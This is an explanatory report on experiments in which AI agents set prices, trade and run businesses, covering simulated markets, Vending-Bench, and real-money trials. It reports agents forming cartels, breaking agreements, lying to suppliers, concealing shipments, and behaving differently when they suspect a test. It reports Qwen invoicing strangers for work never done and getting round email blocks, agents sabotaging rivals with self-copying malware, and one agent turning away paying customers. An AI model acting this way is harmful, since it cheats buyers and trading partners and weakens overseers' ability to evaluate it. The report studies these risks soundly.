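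Karten and colleagues describe the crash as firms undercutting each other to below the unit cost of $1. But firms could also fail at higher prices. If the five shared the buyers equally, each would make six sales a day and need to charge at least $1.33 to cover its unit costs and overheads. A firm with 18 sales a day would need to charge only $1.11. The cheapest firm could therefore survive at a price that ruined the others, and an investigator who looked only for sales below $1 would miss this.

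The market also took 5% of each firm's cash every day. A firm that charged $1 could pay its overheads for 250 days without this deduction, but for only about 51 with it. This made it hard for any firm to save enough to outlast a price war.

More firms failed when buyers compared more of them. A price cut attracts nobody if each buyer sees only one firm, but if each sees all five, the cheapest firm gets all 30 sales. When buyers saw all five, more than 65% of firms failed under every model, including Sonnet, even if all five had instructions to keep their prices above cost. This is evidence against the view that buyers' agents will protect them by checking every offer, because in this market more comparison worsened the price war and left buyers with fewer sellers.

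That conclusion depends on no new firm entering. In a real market, a seller charging $3.42 for something that costs $1 would attract competitors unless entry was slow or expensive. The rates also come from few runs; the 87% figure, for example, is 13 firms out of 15.

Sonnet's price of $1.94 is 46% above the $1.33 at which five equal firms would cover their costs, though Karten and colleagues treat the result as a viable market with thin margins. A competition economist might ask why none of the five firms tried to undercut the others at $1.80.

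### High prices without any messages

Language models have also kept prices well above the competitive level in other markets, without exchanging messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had built for learning programs. The agents set prices for 300 rounds. They could see both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds and their own sales and profits, but not the rule that linked prices to demand. After each round, each agent wrote plans and insights for its own later use.

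Fish and colleagues told the agents that their "TOP PRIORITY" was to maximise long-run profit, and no instruction mentioned collusion. They tested two versions of the prompt, running each 21 times. One included an instruction not to "take actions which undermine profitability", and the other included a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts. Under the first, they were substantially higher, sometimes above what a monopolist would choose, and profits came close to the monopoly level. Agents given the first prompt consistently said, when asked, that a lower price usually sells more, so the second prompt's reminder of this changed what agents emphasised without telling them anything new. A company could raise its prices by choosing one harmless-looking sentence over another, and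 a regulator reading the prompt would find nothing suspicious.

Part of the reason was that the agents were trying to avoid price wars. To test this, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early round and replaced the agent's plans with a sentence from another run about avoiding a price war. The agents then set substantially higher prices than they had the first time. This shows that plans to avoid a price war can raise prices, but it is weaker evidence that they usually did, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. The agents also tended to follow a rival's price cuts and increases for several rounds, as Calvano's programs did.

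Fish and colleagues found that their results with GPT-4, now an old model, also hold with GPT-5.2. Unlike Calvano's programs, these agents reached high prices without special training.

### Sellers running on different models

Rival firms will often buy their software from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this case with four sellers and the cheapest model from each of four developers. Each agent had to "maximize the firm's cumulative profit over the long run" in a game of unknown length. It saw the last 20 rounds and its own short notes. Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each, with 200 rounds per run.

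Buyers in this market, as in the GPT-4 experiment, don't all go to the cheapest seller. The share of customers who choose seller i is

qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (Σⱼ e^((2 − pⱼ)/0.25) + 1)

where pᵢ is that seller's price, the sum covers all four sellers, and the 1 represents customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs 1 to supply. The competitive price is 1.33, and a monopolist who owned all four sellers would charge 2.05. If one seller cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 a round, and the others drop to 0.08. That is about what they would earn under ordinary competition, so an undercut seller still has a business. Sellers had no overheads and couldn't go bankrupt, so neither this market nor the GPT-4 one could have produced a crash.

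The table uses the same scale as Calvano's experiments, with 0% for competitive profits and 100% for monopoly profits.

| The four sellers | Average price | Profit on this scale |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
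| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers' low profits came from overpricing, not competition. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing, which hurt both sellers and customers.

The theory of collusion leaves open how sellers who can't talk settle on the same high price. Claude and Gemini sellers dealt with this by opening at the same price as every other seller running their model, 3.00 for Gemini and 2.50 for Claude. Prices then fell for up to 30 rounds and mostly stopped falling. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a more trivial example of agents behaving alike: of 30 agents that began building a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Shared habits can also hurt sellers. In four of the all-Gemini runs, prices settled at 3.00, where each seller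 earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition.

Fear of punishment doesn't explain these high prices very well. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini seller, the Gemini seller cut its own price in the next round only 22% of the time. Claude sellers did so 18% of the time, and DeepSeek sellers 31%. Lee calls the outcome collusion, but under the stricter definition that Calvano and colleagues use, it looks more like inertia. A seller that experimented could have found a profitable price cut, much as the meme agents could have earned more from harmless posts.

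The agents' notes don't settle the matter. Fish and colleagues found that worrying about price wars raised prices. DeepSeek agents mentioned a price war in 53% of rounds and Claude agents in 4%, yet DeepSeek's prices were lower. But an agent may also write about a price war because it is already in one.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Markets with Gemini tended to settle at high prices because Gemini started highest, while prices in the market with one seller of each model were close to competitive. After Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, no individual mixing effect passed his main significance test, although the price drop in the four-model market passed a second test.

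The more robust finding is that, among the three models that kept prices high in at least some markets, the one that did most to raise them earned the least. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and DeepSeek earned about a fifth more. Economists have long predicted this for price leaders, whose rivals sell more by charging slightly less.

This matters for the selection argument because owners who copied whichever agent earned most would replace Gemini with DeepSeek, and Lee's all-DeepSeek markets had much lower prices than the mixed ones. Selection would then help buyers by removing the sellers that keep prices up. Lee didn't test this, and owners might instead copy the agents in the most profitable market, which had no DeepSeek sellers.

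### Agents that can write to each other

Agents settle on a shared price much more easily when they can communicate. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents faced the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

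When Anthropic removed the channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board. Anthropic also counts this as collusion, but the evidence is weaker because sellers with identical costs also match prices exactly in Bertrand's model of competition, where they all charge cost. We would need to know how high the matched price was to distinguish collusion from competition, and Anthropic doesn't report the price or the number of runs.

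### A year of vending machines

The longest record of agents setting prices against each other comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business. In the company's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day for the location. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Andon Labs tells the model in its prompt that it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance at the end of the year.

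In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each gets its own score. Customers almost always pick the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

Claude World reports that in February Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a cartel to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Opus 4.8, released in May, fixed prices less often. After one agreement it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and it frequently threatened a price war against agents that charged less than agreed. When it refused to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid a penalty.

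Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five Arena games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every cartel but finished last. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization".

Five games is a small sample, so Andon Labs did 24 more runs in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8. Email volume can't fully explain the gap, because the share of Fable 5's emails that proposed coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

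In July, Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed to sell drinks from vending machines. Drinks cost each of them $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). If customers always choose the cheapest machine, undercutting like this is very profitable until the rivals respond. Selling to a third of the customers at a 65-cent margin earns about 22 cents per customer in the market, and selling to all of them at a 64-cent margin earns nearly three times as much.

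Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Vending Times (2026) reports that it broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a machine alone, a figure that some press reports mistakenly give as its result in this contest.

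In September, by contrast, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported four Arena games in which none of the three models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

All three models nevertheless deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had for months charged prices about 21% lower than it had really paid. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for sodas but told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and not received. The rival matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and Grok 4.7 added to its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the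 model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had invented the number.

Opus 5.5 told both lies while running a machine alone, so a profit target and a gullible supplier were enough, even without competing agents. The September results also show that a model can refuse to fix prices and still cheat the people it trades with, so testing for one of these harms is a poor substitute for testing for the other.

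The July agreements don't seem to have protected profits much. Sol made 23% less in the Arena than it did alone, and Opus 5 made 37% less. In September, without any cartels, the three models made between 12% and 27% less. The comparison is rough because the models changed, but it fits the record of broken agreements.

### Which differences have researchers tested?

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single contrast explains the results.

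| | The Crash | GPT-4 pairs | Four-seller markets | Pricing game | Vending-Bench Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sellers** | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 to 8 | 3 or 4 |
| **Messages between sellers** | None | None | None | Private channel in some versions | Email |
| **What buyers see and do** | See 1, 3 or 5 firms and take the cheapest | See both prices, but some pay more | See all prices, but some pay more | Not reported | See all machines and nearly always take the cheapest |
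| **Time horizon** | 365 days | 300 rounds | 200 rounds, end unknown to sellers | Not reported | One year, end known to sellers |
| **Instruction** | Not published for ordinary firms | Maximise long-run profit, in two wordings | Maximise long-run profit | Maximise own profit | Final bank balance is all that counts |
| **Can sellers go bankrupt?** | Yes | No | No | Not reported | Yes |
| **Models** | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4 | Cheap models from four developers | Claude | Usually several in one game |
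| **Runs** | 3 per setting | 21 per wording | 20 per combination | Not reported | 4 to 6 per contest since June |
| **Result** | Ruin under two models, none under the third | High prices | Anything from competitive to near monopoly | Cartels with the channel, matching prices without | Cartels until July, none in September |

The evidence is strongest that the choice of model affects how agents price. When Karten and colleagues changed only the model, bankruptcy rates ranged from 0% to 87%. Lee did the same in a different market, and profits ranged from below the competitive level to 79% of the way from that level to monopoly profits. But knowing who developed a model predicts little about how it will price. Gemini 3 Flash undercut its rivals to ruin in the Crash, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened with the highest prices in Lee's markets. No experiment has tested the same version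 in both settings, so the difference could come from the version or the market.

Fish and colleagues tested the effect of wording with enough runs to be convincing. Karten and colleagues tested the effect of how many firms buyers compare, but with only three runs per setting. The evidence on communication is less complete. The GPT-4 pairs reached high prices without exchanging messages, and Sol's $2.14 showed that messages aren't enough to keep prices high. How much a private channel adds is still unknown, because the one experiment that removed it did not report price levels.

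We can only guess how the number of sellers, the length of the game and the agents' memory affect the outcome, because these changed from one experiment to the next along with everything else. Memory is a plausible explanation for the different results, since firms in the Crash saw only the previous day's rival prices, while the GPT-4 agents saw a hundred rounds of them. Calvano's programs also competed harder when they couldn't remember past prices.

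The Arena's results suggest that sellers don't always ruin each other when the cheapest takes nearly all the customers and everyone has overheads to pay. Its customers nearly always chose the cheapest option and, as in the Crash, its agents paid $2 a day, could go bankrupt and played for a year. Yet the September models turned $500 into an average of at least $7,930 each without a cartel. They were newer models and could keep notes all year. They also cleared more than $20 a day after expenses, so the $2 fee was a much smaller burden for them than for a firm in the Crash with six customers.

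## Do simulated failures predict harm to a real economy?

In simulations, AI agents have lied to suppliers, formed cartels and driven each other bankrupt, but no one outside the experiments lost money. Predicting economic harm from these results requires inferring that agents would behave in much the same way when the trade is real, and that the damage would spread beyond the market where it starts.

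### When a model suspects a test

If models treat a simulated vending machine as a game, the simulations exaggerate the danger. A model that cheats in a game may be honest in a real business, just as a person who bluffs at poker may be honest at work. Andon Labs found some evidence of models treating the simulation as a game in the reasoning of Claude Fable 5, which at one point argued that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

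But the same model refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. If Fable 5 had thought nothing in the simulation mattered, it would have had no reason to refuse. Andon Labs warns against reading too much into one evaluation, but suggests that the model may avoid what is easiest to detect rather than what does the most harm. Fraud is easier to detect than a quiet agreement on prices. If that explanation is right, the lies and cartels could carry over to real markets where nobody is checking.

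Awareness of the simulation can also improve behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8, which seemed to refuse collusion only to avoid a penalty, sometimes speculated about what punishments the designers had programmed, according to Andon Labs. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave ethical reasons for refusing to collude. A model that behaves well only to avoid a penalty might behave worse in a real market that has no such penalty. In that case, the simulation would understate the danger.

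The comparison with poker also assumes that models can tell a game from reality. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, Andon Labs' co-founder doubts that they do this reliably enough for the distinction to restrain them.

Newer models are more likely to suspect that they are being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 spent a simulated year running a vending machine and wondering whether it was in a test. It remembered details from the benchmark's paper, and it took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and negotiated weakly, and it finished twelfth.

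*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on how such suspicion affects cheating. It gave models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, and in some runs the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the line made little difference (57% and 53%).

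The true gap for Fable 5.2 may be wider, because the model may have suspected a test even without the line. Suppose it did so in half of those runs, and that suspicion has the same effect as being told. Its cheating rate x when it suspected nothing would then satisfy

0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × x = 34%, so x = 61%

peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one obvious trap. On an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 cheated anyway.

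In Anthropic's own audits of a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct a simulated result for the effect of awareness. The correction might lower the estimated danger for Fable 5 and would probably raise it for Fable 5.2.

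### What small markets leave out

A model that behaved identically in a simulation and in the real economy could still do different amounts of harm. Most of the simulated markets had between two and twelve sellers, and new competitors usually couldn't enter. Two sellers can keep prices high much more easily than twenty can, so a cartel among three simulated vending machines is weak evidence of what would happen in a city with hundreds. Simulated buyers also couldn't sue or dispute a card payment. Leaving out these checks on sellers makes the simulations look worse than real trade.

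Simulations can also leave out details in ways that make outcomes look better than they would be in a real economy. Huang and Xiao's simulated car renters, for example, read contracts far more often than real shoppers do. Real customers are also harder to predict than simulated ones. Agents did worse in a real shop than in the vending simulation. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said the main reason was that people could talk to the agent and "created all of these strange scenarios". A scheme that worked on simulated customers may fail on people, but people may also find ways to exploit the agent.

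### A market among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which the company let AI agents trade its employees' belongings. Each of 69 employees received a budget of $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's messaging system, without human approval of any deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to exchange the goods. One employee's agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

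Anthropic ran the market four times but carried out the deals from only one run, in which Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In two of the other runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The mean price was about $20. In one case, the same seller's folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

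The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals almost exactly as the others did (4.06 and 4.05, where 4 is fair to both sides). Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku. If the model made no difference to them, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

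This is evidence that a better agent can win a larger share of the gains from trade, but it isn't extraction, because both sides agreed to the deals and presumably expected to benefit. The stronger agent moved a couple of dollars from one side to the other. With larger sums, that could still worsen inequality, particularly if the losers can't tell they are losing. The price gap also comes from deals that nobody carried out, since no Haiku agent took part in the run with real exchanges.

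Project Deal provides even less evidence about competition. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The participants were colleagues who would see each other again, and no agent was removed for selling too little. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on the prices it got.

### Businesses with real money

The next trial put agents under more pressure to earn money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* asked three models to come up with business ideas and make as much profit as possible from real customers. Each model started five businesses with $1,000 apiece on 30 November 2026 and ran them for 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

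| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models. Fable sold products such as energy reports for builders and printed funeral programmes, but spent about $1,700 to bring in $698. Astra came first by spending very little. It applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor who was available in time.

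An owner who kept only the model with the smallest loss would therefore keep the one that sold nothing. The 77-hour limit probably contributed to this, because each business's loss included its advertising, but the run ended before many satisfied customers could return. Judging the models over so short a period is the same mistake as replacing an agent for one bad month, although here it rewarded idleness rather than extraction.

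Gemini came closest to extraction. It promised customers things it did not yet have, and it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do. Faisal does not report that Gemini's promises cost anyone money, and with a single sale they can't have deceived many buyers into paying. The 15 businesses sold different things, so the trial did not show how agents treat customers when competing for them. It also could not show whether agents would send spam if the rules allowed it.

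An earlier trial without such rules went much worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models were each given $300 and a computer and told to make as much money as they could within 72 hours. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to audit people's software and emailed them free reports. When email providers blocked its messages, it sent invoices through the payment company Stripe, partly because Stripe would deliver them by email. It billed strangers $12,350 for unordered work that it had not done. The model considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action".

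Grok 4.5 gathered about 780 email addresses of job seekers and repeatedly offered them a paid CV-rewriting service. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. The seven agents sent 2,797 emails in total, and their only income was $5 that Grok paid itself. Bottleneck Labs stopped the two agents and cancelled the invoices. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier 24-hour trial that also produced lies and spam but no new revenue.

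So agents have attempted extraction outside simulations. Each agent ran alone, so a demand for quick money was enough to prompt the attempt without competition. The attempts failed partly because real markets have defences that the simulations lacked, such as limits on email and recipients who complain. But Qwen found a way around one of those defences. The person who finally stopped it was watching an experiment, and a firm running hundreds of such agents might not have been watching them.

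These trials also suggest that success in a simulation is a poor guide to success in real trade. Andon Labs reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored highest in its vending simulation and never lied in it. GPT-6 Astra's successor sold nothing to real customers, while Fable 5.2, twelfth in the simulation, made almost all the sales. A model that can't yet run a profitable business has limited ability to exploit a large market. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent needs less skill to send a false invoice than to build a good product.

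### Has it happened to a whole economy?

None of these experiments or trials shows competing AI agents harming a whole economy. The evidence from petrol stations and apartment rents concerns single industries, and Kulveit and colleagues' forecast that people will lose influence depends on AI replacing most human work.

There may not be an economy of agents yet in which such harm could appear. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, set four conditions for a society of agents: its members have their own objectives, share rules, act autonomously, and interact in large numbers over a long time. They argue that no existing system meets all four. Most economic simulations give agents their own objectives but are small and tightly constrained.

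The absence of a documented disaster is therefore weak evidence of safety. Researchers can still examine how a local failure could spread, and some of the mechanisms are familiar from human markets.

### Many copies of one mistake

Hadfield and Koh's warning about buyers whose agents share a bias applies to sellers too. If a hundred shops each have an independent 2% chance of ordering too much stock, about two will. If all hundred use the same agent with the same information, there may be a 2% chance that they all order too much.

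The average number of failures is two in both cases, so testing a single agent can't distinguish them. The spread around that average depends on the correlation ρ between the agents' mistakes:

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

where n is the number of agents and p is each agent's chance of failure. For the hundred shops, the standard deviation is 1.4 failures when ρ is 0, 4.6 when ρ is 0.1 and 14 when ρ is 1. Even a weak correlation makes a bad year much worse.

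Anthropic has found many examples of agents acting alike. When it asked a group of agents to build something impressive, more than half chose to build either a ray tracer or a compiler that can compile its own code. Agents working on similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards.

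Discussion among agents does not always correct a shared mistake. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that pointed to the right one were divided among them. Groups running on most models chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, while a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, so better models may reduce this problem.

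Real agents should vary more than those in Anthropic's experiments, because they will have different histories and run on models from different companies. Anthropic accepts this but still expects agents facing the same situation to behave more alike than people would. How much more alike they are depends partly on whether a few agents take most of the work.

### Falling pay and concentration

A human freelancer can do only so many jobs at once, but an owner can run many copies of a successful agent. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) studied the consequences in a simulated labour market. In each round, an agent could bid for jobs or train to improve its skills. Clients chose between agents by price and reputation.

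In a test of concentration, 100 agents acted at random, and the Gini coefficient measured how unevenly work was spread among them. The coefficient is 0 when every agent gets the same amount and close to 1 when one agent gets nearly everything. It was 0.70 with a single type of job, but fell to 0.24 with 64 types, each with its own reputation score, because agents could find separate niches. These figures show what the market's rules can do on their own, but not how language models would behave under them.

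When Chiu and colleagues brought eight language models and two simple programs into the market, the most successful model, GPT-OSS-120B, took 15% of it. No agent could take more than three of the 16 jobs listed in each round, which made it hard for any of them to dominate. GPT-OSS-120B won mainly by charging little. Its winning bids averaged 55% of what the client had offered to pay, compared with 74% for GPT-5.

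Agents also trained less when the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices than when bids were secret, because they undercut each other and pay kept falling. Clients paid less at first, but the agents gave up skills that would have helped later clients. This is some of the most direct evidence that competition can make language-model agents more short-sighted.

The result also depended on the contract, which originally paid agents the same fee however well they did the job. When Chiu and colleagues tied payment to quality, agents trained more and the market produced more value. The simulation doesn't show that an entire labour market would behave the same way, since all its agents worked on one platform and clients followed a fixed scoring rule.

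### Queues and fishing grounds

Agents can also harm each other by overusing a shared resource. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a computer system with limited capacity. They had no way to coordinate, and soon set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Each agent had a reason to send more requests. If the system picks requests at random, an agent that sends twice as many as its rivals is about twice as likely to get through. Once every agent sends twice as many, their chances are the same as before and the system has twice as many requests to process. The agents could all be honest and obedient and still cause the overload.

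A shared resource that has to regrow can disappear altogether. GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti, Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2024, had five agents share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. After each month's fishing, the remaining stock doubled, up to 100 tonnes. Each agent could therefore take 10 tonnes a month forever. If each took 11, the first four months would start with 100, 90, 70 and 30 tonnes, and the agents would empty the lake in the fourth.

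Only the most capable models of the time kept the resource going, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did considerably better when asked to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Those models are now old, but the job queue and the poor results of large groups in the 2026 simulation with hundreds of agents suggest that the problem has persisted.

Other evidence suggests that newer models are better at ending conflicts. Anthropic gave three agents control of the same server and told each to rewrite its software in a different programming language, without mentioning the others. Agents on every model sabotaged each other, sometimes with self-copying malware. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, whereas 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. However, the most capable models often locked out their rivals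 before making peace, so in a real company the damage might come before the truce.

The effects of an overload can spread beyond one system if other people rely on it. Thousands of shopping agents flooding a payment network would also block people who had nothing to do with the agents, whereas a queue in an experiment has no other users. Anthropic's experiment makes this wider harm plausible but doesn't measure how likely it is.

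### Traders who react to each other

Financial markets can spread a failure much faster, because traders respond to prices that other traders have just moved. Suppose a 1% fall leads some investors to sell, which lowers the price by a further k%, and that fall has the same effect in turn. The total fall is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k) per cent

The fall is 2% if k is 0.5 and 10% if k is 0.9. If k reaches 1, the fall continues until something outside the process stops it.

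The best-known example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of American shares dropped about 600 points in a few minutes, bringing its loss for the day to almost 1,000 points, or 9%. It regained most of that sudden drop within about 20 minutes. US regulators traced the crash to a large investor's program selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion in an already volatile market. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

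High-speed traders bought some of these contracts and rapidly traded them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The program used volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb, and the proxy failed once most of the trading was between firms that didn't want to keep what they bought. A five-second halt in futures trading was enough for prices to steady. Others have disputed how much of the crash this sale explains.

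The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules, so Lee and colleagues would call such a market a society of firms, not of agents. A modern agent might detect that the price made no sense and stop selling. But thousands of similar agents might all sell at once if they detected a danger together.

Traders could also set off this feedback on purpose. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports research by finance professors Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who follow price trends. For example, speculators might push the price of a share from $100 to $104. Trend followers then buy and push the price to $110, and the speculators sell to them at around $107. When the price returns to $100, the followers have lost what the speculators gained.

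Each speculator in this example would like to sell before the others, which would end the rise early, so the scheme has the same weakness as a cartel. Dou and Goldstein's work is a warning about what AI traders could do. If they did it, the harm could reach people who never dealt with an agent, for example through their pension funds.

Losses may also change how agents treat others. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters et al., 2026) simulated an economy of small firms run by agents, and many of the firms went bankrupt. In further experiments, financial pressure could change which tools an agent used, and the available ways to relieve that pressure were often harmful, such as illegal trade. One firm's failure could therefore harm others. However, this argument combines results from separate experiments, and each step would have to hold outside the simulation.

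### Effort that cancels out

An economy can also lose a great deal without any crash, if agents spend their effort on outranking each other. The economist Gordon Tullock modelled such contests in 1980. Suppose n people compete for a prize worth V, and each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. Each does best to spend

V × (n − 1) / n²

Ten freelancers competing for a job worth $1,000 to the winner would spend $90 each, or $900 in total, so as a group they gain only $100. Cheaper applications don't help them, because if AI cuts the cost of an application by 90%, each freelancer in this model still spends $90 and produces ten times as much application material, all of which the employer has to read.

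Effort spent on a cover letter isn't wasted if it helps the employer choose well. A carefully tailored letter used to be a sign of a serious applicant, partly because it took time to write. 观潮Guanchao (2026), in *新江湖演义*, an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a study of Freelancer.com after the platform introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters. The letters fitted the jobs better, especially those from people who had previously written weak ones. But the correlation between a letter's fit and getting a callback fell by about 51%, and the correlation between fit and being hired fell by about 79%.

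Employers responded by giving more weight to applicants' past reviews, and the overall rate of hiring did not visibly change. The market kept working because reviews were harder to fake. Newcomers with no reviews are probably worse off because other applicants' easily produced signals led employers to rely more on reviews, much as new sellers lose out when buyers distrust unfamiliar names.

In another study in the same essay, a platform randomly gave some employers AI drafts of job descriptions. Those employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but the researchers saw no increase in the number of people hired. Together, applicants spent about six times as much time applying for these jobs as the employers had saved. People used AI as a writing tool in both studies, so the results show how easily produced text affects a market but not what autonomous agents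 would do with it.

Stock trading has had automated contests of this kind for years. When news changes the value of a share, offers at the old price remain open for an instant, and trading firms race to accept them before their owners can withdraw them. Guanchao also cites a study of Britain's 100 largest listed companies, in which these races accounted for about 22% of trading volume and typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms won more than 80% of them. The study estimated that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by about 17%. Investors pay this extra cost in small amounts on ordinary days, so similar harm could grow across many markets without looking like a crisis.

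## Can market rules and training change the outcome?

An exchange could end the races over share prices by collecting orders for a fraction of a second and processing them together. Being a few millionths of a second faster would then rarely matter, although traders would want profit as much as before. People who hold the fourth view expect rules to change behaviour in markets full of AI agents too. They think people can change the outcome through the rules agents trade under and the training that shapes them, so neither competition nor the agents' character settles it.

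Tomašev and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, call an economy of agents a "sandbox economy". They describe such an economy by whether somebody designed it or it simply grew, and by how permeable it is, meaning how easily trouble inside it reaches the human economy. They expect a vast and highly permeable one to emerge by accident unless people act. They still want agents to compete, and cite a traffic-control study in which overall welfare was highest with decentralised competition.

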